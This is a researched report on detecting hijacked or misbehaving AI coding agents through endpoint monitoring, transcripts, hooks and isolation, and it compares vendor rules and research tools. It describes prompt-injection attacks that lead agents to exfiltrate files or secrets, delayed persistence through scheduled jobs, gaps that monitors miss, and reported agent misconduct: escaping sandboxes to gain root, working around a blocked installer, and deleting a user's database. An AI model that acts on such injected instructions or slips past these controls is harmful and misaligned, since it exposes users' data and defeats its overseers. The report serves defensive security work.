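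Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that there are two separate questions: whether reasoning reflects the model's real computation, and whether a monitor can use it to catch misbehaviour. The second matters more for a SOC. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), OpenAI has said that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity behind the Hugging Face intrusion if that monitoring had been running. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, but it is believable because METR's researchers found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

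An investigator can use the agent's stated reasoning as a lead, but shouldn't close an alert because that reasoning sounds innocent. The user's prompt and the recorded tool calls are more reliable evidence.

### What transcripts and system events each miss

Even an accurate transcript can omit an attack. To measure this, King and colleagues gave ten detectors the transcript, prompt and list of tools, then the system calls alone, then all of these together. The table gives the detectors' average scores for ranking attacks above harmless sessions. Guessing would score 50%.

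| Kind of attack | Transcript, prompt and tool list | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered tool copies passwords into a log | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Misleading reference planted in retrieved text | 91% | 70% | 93% |
| Manipulation of the agent's preferences | 69% | 70% | 83% |

In the first kind of attack, the tool's own code read the password and wrote it to the log, and neither step appeared in the transcript. The second kind worked entirely through text and left no distinctive system calls. Using both the transcript and system calls gave the best average score for 11 of the 12 kinds of attack in the study.

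These averages come from tests in which the detectors had trained on the same kinds of attack. On unfamiliar kinds, seven of the ten detectors did best when they had prompts and transcripts as well as system calls. One of the seven rose from 75% with system calls alone to 85% with both. The other three, including the most accurate detector in the study, did best with system calls alone. Four of the ten detectors used only numerical features, such as counts of tool calls, so they couldn't judge whether an action matched the meaning of the request.

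### Joining the two records on one machine

King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, so they knew which system calls belonged to it. On a developer's laptop, other programs run at the same time, so software has to work out which events the agent caused.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this on Linux without changing the agent. It reads messages between the agent and the model where the machine encrypts or decrypts them, and it records system events from the agent and the programs the agent starts. It links an event to a model's answer if the process that caused it descends from the agent, if the event follows the answer within half a second, or if a file name or address in the answer reappears in the event. A second language model then checks the combined record for signs of an attack.

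The security test consisted of one prompt injection. A developer's agent was supposed to build a program, but hidden instructions on a web page led it to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions, with high confidence, as inconsistent with its stated goal. Two other cases involved an agent stuck in a loop and six agents interfering with one another. The software slowed three ordinary tasks by 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and a single attack can't show how often the second model would flag a working agent.

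AgentSight's links also break when an action takes effect later. If a hijacked agent adds a line to a start-up script, the operating system, not the agent, starts the outsider's program at the next boot, after the session has ended. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles such delays by attaching a label to each exchange with the model and passing it on to the files, processes and connections that the exchange affects. Any program that later opens a labelled file inherits the label, so an analyst can trace the program's actions back to the original prompt.

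Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In one, an agent created a scheduled job that connected to an attacker an hour later. In the other, an instruction that one session saved to a file made a later session run an unwanted command. AgentLoupe traced both attacks to their source and slowed ordinary tasks by 4.5% to 8%. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would have failed in both cases, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

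In the first test, the attacker gave the agent its instructions, so the action matched the request. The test shows that AgentLoupe can find the prompt behind a delayed action, but not that it can tell an authorised action from an unauthorised one. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections. Provenance graphs have the same weakness, and an agent that opens many files makes it worse.

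## What should agent monitoring borrow from endpoint security, and what should it avoid?

Agent monitoring should borrow endpoint security's practices of alerting on serious outcomes and recording which process started which. Agents should also have their own accounts, so that their actions don't look like their users'. Companies should avoid exempting trusted agents from detection or treating every alert about an agent as an emergency. Vendors and governments recommended much of this in 2026 but published few measurements of how well it works.

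### Alerts on serious outcomes

Some endpoint rules fire on an outcome that matters in itself, such as a password leaving the machine or a new program that starts at every login. These rules suit agents because they can raise an alert without anyone first deciding whether the agent is hijacked, overstepping or working normally. Elastic wants them to stay at high severity for trusted agents too.

The evidence for these rules is encouraging but limited. AgentSpy's fixed rules caught most of the attacks in a small test with no false alarms, and in the public incidents, the actions most likely to set off a rule also crossed a boundary on the machine. But outcome rules can't detect damage that an agent does with its ordinary access, as when one deleted Lemkin's database. Some rules also fire only after a secret has leaked.

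Working agents also sometimes produce serious outcomes, so analysts will spend some time on false alarms from each rule. A company can limit this by choosing outcomes that its own agents rarely need. If its developers never use tunnels to make programs on their laptops reachable from the internet, every new tunnel is worth checking. A web agency that uses tunnels to show clients unfinished sites would need a different rule.

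### Recording that an agent was involved

An endpoint product can record that an AI tool started a process, directly or through other processes, so an analyst knows to look for a prompt and a session record. One Elastic rule records the programs AI tools start, including routine ones such as git status. Elastic treats the matches as background until secrets, tunnels or persistence appear. On the laptop Elastic investigated, the rule recorded a command that reads Claude Code's login token from the macOS keychain. That looks like theft, but Elastic notes that Claude Code's documentation describes it as expected.

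In February, Elastic (2026) published a rule that starts from the alert instead. It takes nearly any alert from Elastic's endpoint software and checks whether an AI tool is among the ancestors of the process. If so, it raises another alert, rated "critical" with a risk score of 99 out of 100. Elastic's reason is that the activity could come from prompt injection, a malicious skill or tampered software.

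That rating seems too high. An agent in the process tree is useful context, but it doesn't make an alert more likely to be an attack, and Intezer classed 94% of AI-related alerts as noise. A company whose agents set off 20 false endpoint alerts a day could get 20 critical ones as well. The rule also identifies agents mainly by process name, so it misses any agent that isn't on its list.

Even rules written for agents need correcting once they run on real agent activity. In March, Elastic (2026) tuned four such rules and recorded how much noise each change removed.

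| What the rule detects | Noise removed |
|---|---|
| An AI tool opening sensitive files | 74% |
| Changes to an AI tool's settings | 19% |
| An AI tool contacting an unusual domain | 34% |
| Suspicious programs started by the agent OpenClaw | 99% |

The OpenClaw rule was about five weeks old, and nearly all of its noise apparently came from ip and arp, two ordinary networking commands. The percentages don't show how many false alerts remained or whether the changes would also hide attacks.

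### Reviewing whole sessions

A single event rarely shows whether an agent was hijacked, so analysts also need to examine what happened before and after it. Elastic's guide to its rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* tells them to check whether the AI tool opened several sensitive folders in sequence, whether data left the machine around the same time, and whether the tool had recently read a settings file that might contain instructions. For changes to an agent's settings, Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* tells them to review the user's recent prompts.

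The last step depends on the session record, which EDR doesn't collect automatically. King and colleagues got their best results for most kinds of attack by combining transcripts with system calls, so the session record is probably worth collecting. Scoring chains of alerts, as RapSheet does, could help analysts choose which sessions to read first, though long sessions by working agents might also score highly.

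Official guidance supports this approach. On 1 May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies advise companies to log prompts, tool calls, reasoning and actions, and to flag when an agent's actions differ from its stated intent. They also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against system logs, which would help if a hijacked agent altered its own record.

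The agencies acknowledge that these logs grow large and that much of their content is repetitive, which makes useful signals harder to extract. The logs also require storage and somebody to read them, and they contain private conversations.

### Separate accounts and isolated environments

An agent that runs under its user's account leaves records that look like the user's own. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes session isolation, which avoids this by giving the agent a separate Windows account and a separate session with its own desktop and clipboard. Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent, so if the agent reads a developer's password file, the telemetry shows that the agent did it. Windows can also deny the agent access to the file, which would be hard if the agent and the developer shared an account.

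Microsoft also offers a lighter form, process isolation, which keeps the agent in the user's environment but restricts the files and network domains its code can reach. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already uses it. Microsoft recommends this form for coding agents because it responds quickly, but says it may be too restrictive for work involving many long-running processes.

Intezer recommends running agents in containers or virtual machines for much the same reasons. This keeps agents away from credentials they don't need and makes their behaviour easier to tell from the user's.

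Giving an agent its own account shows whether the agent or the user acted, but not whose instructions the agent followed, so the account alone can't distinguish a hijacked agent from a working one. Limiting what the account can access helps with hijacking mainly by narrowing what counts as normal. If the account can open only one project, an attempt to read another project's files fails, and that failure is a better clue than a successful read under the user's account. This is an inference, and nobody seems to have measured how much such limits improve detection.

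Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents gained root on the machines around their sandboxes. Microsoft cites research on models that escape sandboxes as a reason to develop stronger isolation with small virtual machines, a feature still on its roadmap in June. Setting up accounts and permissions takes work, and an agent that keeps running into limits will annoy its user, who may then give it broader access and undo the protection.

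### Blocking hooks for narrow harms

Hooks let outside software inspect an agent's work at fixed points and stop the next step. Uber's hook for catching passwords and keys raised few false alarms, although it only searches for known formats and random-looking strings. Li and colleagues say simple checks like this work well for attacks with a fixed pattern, but fail when a detector has to understand what a tool does or what company policy allows.

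Microsoft's Defender uses hooks for a broader purpose. According to Microsoft, it scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response for signs of prompt injection. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a project's documentation, which contains hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents to an outside address. Defender detects the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the agent before any data leaves. An endpoint rule could fire only later, when the agent opened the file or contacted the address.

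Hostile instructions have no fixed format, and harmless documentation is full of instructions too. Microsoft therefore advises companies to start in audit mode, which records detections without blocking anything, and to review the alerts for one to two weeks before expanding the trial. The last step is to turn on blocking, once they have confirmed that the alerts are accurate.

A short trial can reveal a very inaccurate detector, but it can't show that a detector is precise. Suppose 50 developers each run ten agent sessions a day for ten working days, and Defender raises no false alarms in those 5,000 sessions. The false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 is hijacked and Defender catches 90% of those, only about 13% of its blocks would be correct. That might still be acceptable, because 10,000 sessions a day would produce about six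 wrong blocks, most of which would delay a developer by a few minutes.

Microsoft rates audit-mode alerts "Informational" so that analysts don't treat them as active threats, and busy SOCs tend to leave such alerts unread. A company that never moves beyond audit mode could therefore record a hijacking and not notice it.

Hooks also work only if the agent's maker provides them, and they cover only what passes through the agent. A tampered tool can copy passwords without leaving a trace in the transcript, so a company that uses hooks still needs an endpoint sensor.

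### The dispute over exclusions

An exclusion, or allowlist entry, makes a security product ignore activity it would otherwise flag. The simplest exclusion for agents would cover everything a trusted program such as Claude Code does.

Intezer makes the strongest case for reducing alerts. It says the most valuable thing most SOCs can do is tune their old rules so that a developer running a coding agent doesn't trigger a maximum-severity alert. It argues that exhausted analysts are less likely to notice the tunnel or copied keychain that matters. Elastic worries more about what analysts would lose and opposes suppressing alerts on serious outcomes. Sophos takes a middle position, tuning some rules for known agents and letting others fire no matter who or what caused the activity.

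These positions are closer than they sound. Intezer recommends tuning rules rather than exempting agents, and Elastic tunes its own rules for AI tools. The two companies would probably disagree most about risky but common actions, such as a developer's agent opening a tunnel.

Intezer's figures partly support both ignoring AI-related alerts and investigating them. If its customers had ignored every such alert, they would have avoided about 68,700 false alarms. An exclusion for agents on endpoints wouldn't have hidden the confirmed attacks Intezer describes, which were phishing emails. But the customers would also have missed many of the roughly 4,200 cases of unsafe use, and if an outsider had hijacked one of their agents, they would have had no alert to investigate.

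A blanket exclusion is dangerous because it would still apply to a hijacked agent, which is the same signed program. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. Because a trusted agent took every action, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

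Narrow exclusions avoid most of this risk. Elastic's fix for the OpenClaw rule seems to have exempted two networking commands rather than the agent, and it still removed 99% of the noise. A hijacked agent could use those commands unnoticed, but would learn little from them beyond details of the network. Rapid7 could likewise exempt Claude Code's search for Python versions without ignoring anything else the agent does.

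Narrow exclusions take more work because someone has to write each one and revise it when the agent changes. A SOC can also keep recording the excluded events silently, as Sophos does with its minor rules, so that analysts can search them after an incident.

### Severity labels and single techniques

Vendors set many severity labels when a human intruder was the likely explanation for an action. Intezer traced more than half of the "critical" verdicts in its AI-related data to one mistaken rule. It also points out that activity without the user's knowledge used to suggest that an attacker had taken over the machine. Now an analyst first has to find out whether an agent did it.

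An alert's severity should depend more on what the agent reached or changed than on how much its method resembles an intruder's. Copying every password in a keychain would still be rated serious, while an oddly formatted command that only lists files would not. Lowering the severity is also risky, because analysts may then never open the alert.

Normal work can also set off alerts on a single common technique. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* describes a rule that fires when an AI tool starts a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. Elastic calls it unusual for AI tools to compile code autonomously. That seems wrong for coding agents, because in many programming languages an agent has to compile code before testing it. In *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, Elastic more realistically warns that developers testing new AI integrations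 will naturally set off that rule. Compiler launches and connections to unusual domains are both worth recording as context for a more serious alert, but neither is a good reason to interrupt an analyst.

### Benchmarks with too many attacks

Attacks make up 14% of the tasks in ADR-Bench and 41% of those that Li and colleagues used from AgentDojo. Li and colleagues say that ADR-Bench isn't meant to match how often attacks occur in production. Benchmarks need plenty of attacks to measure recall, but precision on such a benchmark is almost no guide to precision in production.

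The detector ALRPHFS had 91% precision on AgentDojo. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same but only one session in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 0.15%.

Vendors could avoid this problem by reporting recall on staged attacks separately from the false-positive rate on a long run of ordinary work. Measuring that false-positive rate is expensive but possible, because analysts would have to label only the sessions that raised alerts. Nearly all the rest are harmless. A company with the 10,000 sessions a day that Li and colleagues report for Uber could collect 100,000 in ten days, though it would be testing a detector on its employees' private data.

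### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

EDR can stop a program within moments, which helps when an agent is about to send a password to an outsider. But stopping an agent that is working properly can do damage. For example, an agent reorganising a database may have changed the tables but not yet updated the application that reads them. If EDR kills the agent at that point, the application may stop working.

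To reduce such damage, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies be able to roll a system back to a known good state, and that monitoring be able to pause an agent as well as raise an alert. They also want a person to approve in advance actions that could do serious harm or can't be undone, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent. But approval works only if people pay attention, which is hard when they get dozens of requests in a session.

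An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying another way to do the same thing, as Codex did with the Python installer. The agencies suggest automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which could block several methods at once. If a product cut off the agent's internet access instead of blocking one download tool, the agent could still edit and test local files while somebody investigated. The product would have to enforce the restriction outside the agent's control, or the agent might try to get around that too.

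### What vendors offered by late 2026

Microsoft had released some functions for general use, but others were still in preview or had only just been announced.

| Company | Function | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inventory of agents on company machines | Generally available since October |
| Microsoft | Detection and blocking of prompt injection through hooks | Preview in June, with an extension announced in November |
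| Microsoft | Process and session isolation on Windows | Early preview announced in June |
| Elastic | Endpoint rules for AI tools | Published and in production |
| SentinelOne | Product that links prompts with later actions | Unveiled in October |
| CrowdStrike | Controls for "rogue" agents | Launched in November |

Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the release of the inventory, which lists each agent by user, device and type. Claude Code running in 15 project folders therefore counts as one agent. The inventory helps a company see where agents run, and Shteinberg writes that security teams can also search it for agents set to approve their own actions. But it can't show which of the 15 projects contained a hostile instruction.

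The blocking function was much more limited at first. In June it supported only Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, and only on Windows machines receiving test versions of Defender's updates. Miller's independent analysis, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (2026), called the range of protected agents narrow but important and noted that users would need one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced an extension of this protection on 17 November.

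SentinelOne's chief product officer, Chris Corde, went further in an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, saying that the company's new product follows an agent from the first prompt to every later action and detects "drift from intent". Ordinary endpoint telemetry can't support that comparison between actions and intent, but Corde offered no recall or false-positive rate for the product. He also said, incorrectly, that Claude on a user's device effectively has the language model built in, when the model runs on remote servers.

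In *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, CrowdStrike promises to find unapproved AI tools, protect agents and respond to threats. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe*, reports the launch of the controls for rogue agents. Both sources describe what the products are for but don't show how often they work. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how well any vendor's product detects hijacked agents, and Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for its blocking function.

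Official advice is more cautious than the vendors' marketing. The six agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, only the permissions its task requires, and no ability to alter its logs. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account, with access to source code and passwords, does not follow this advice.
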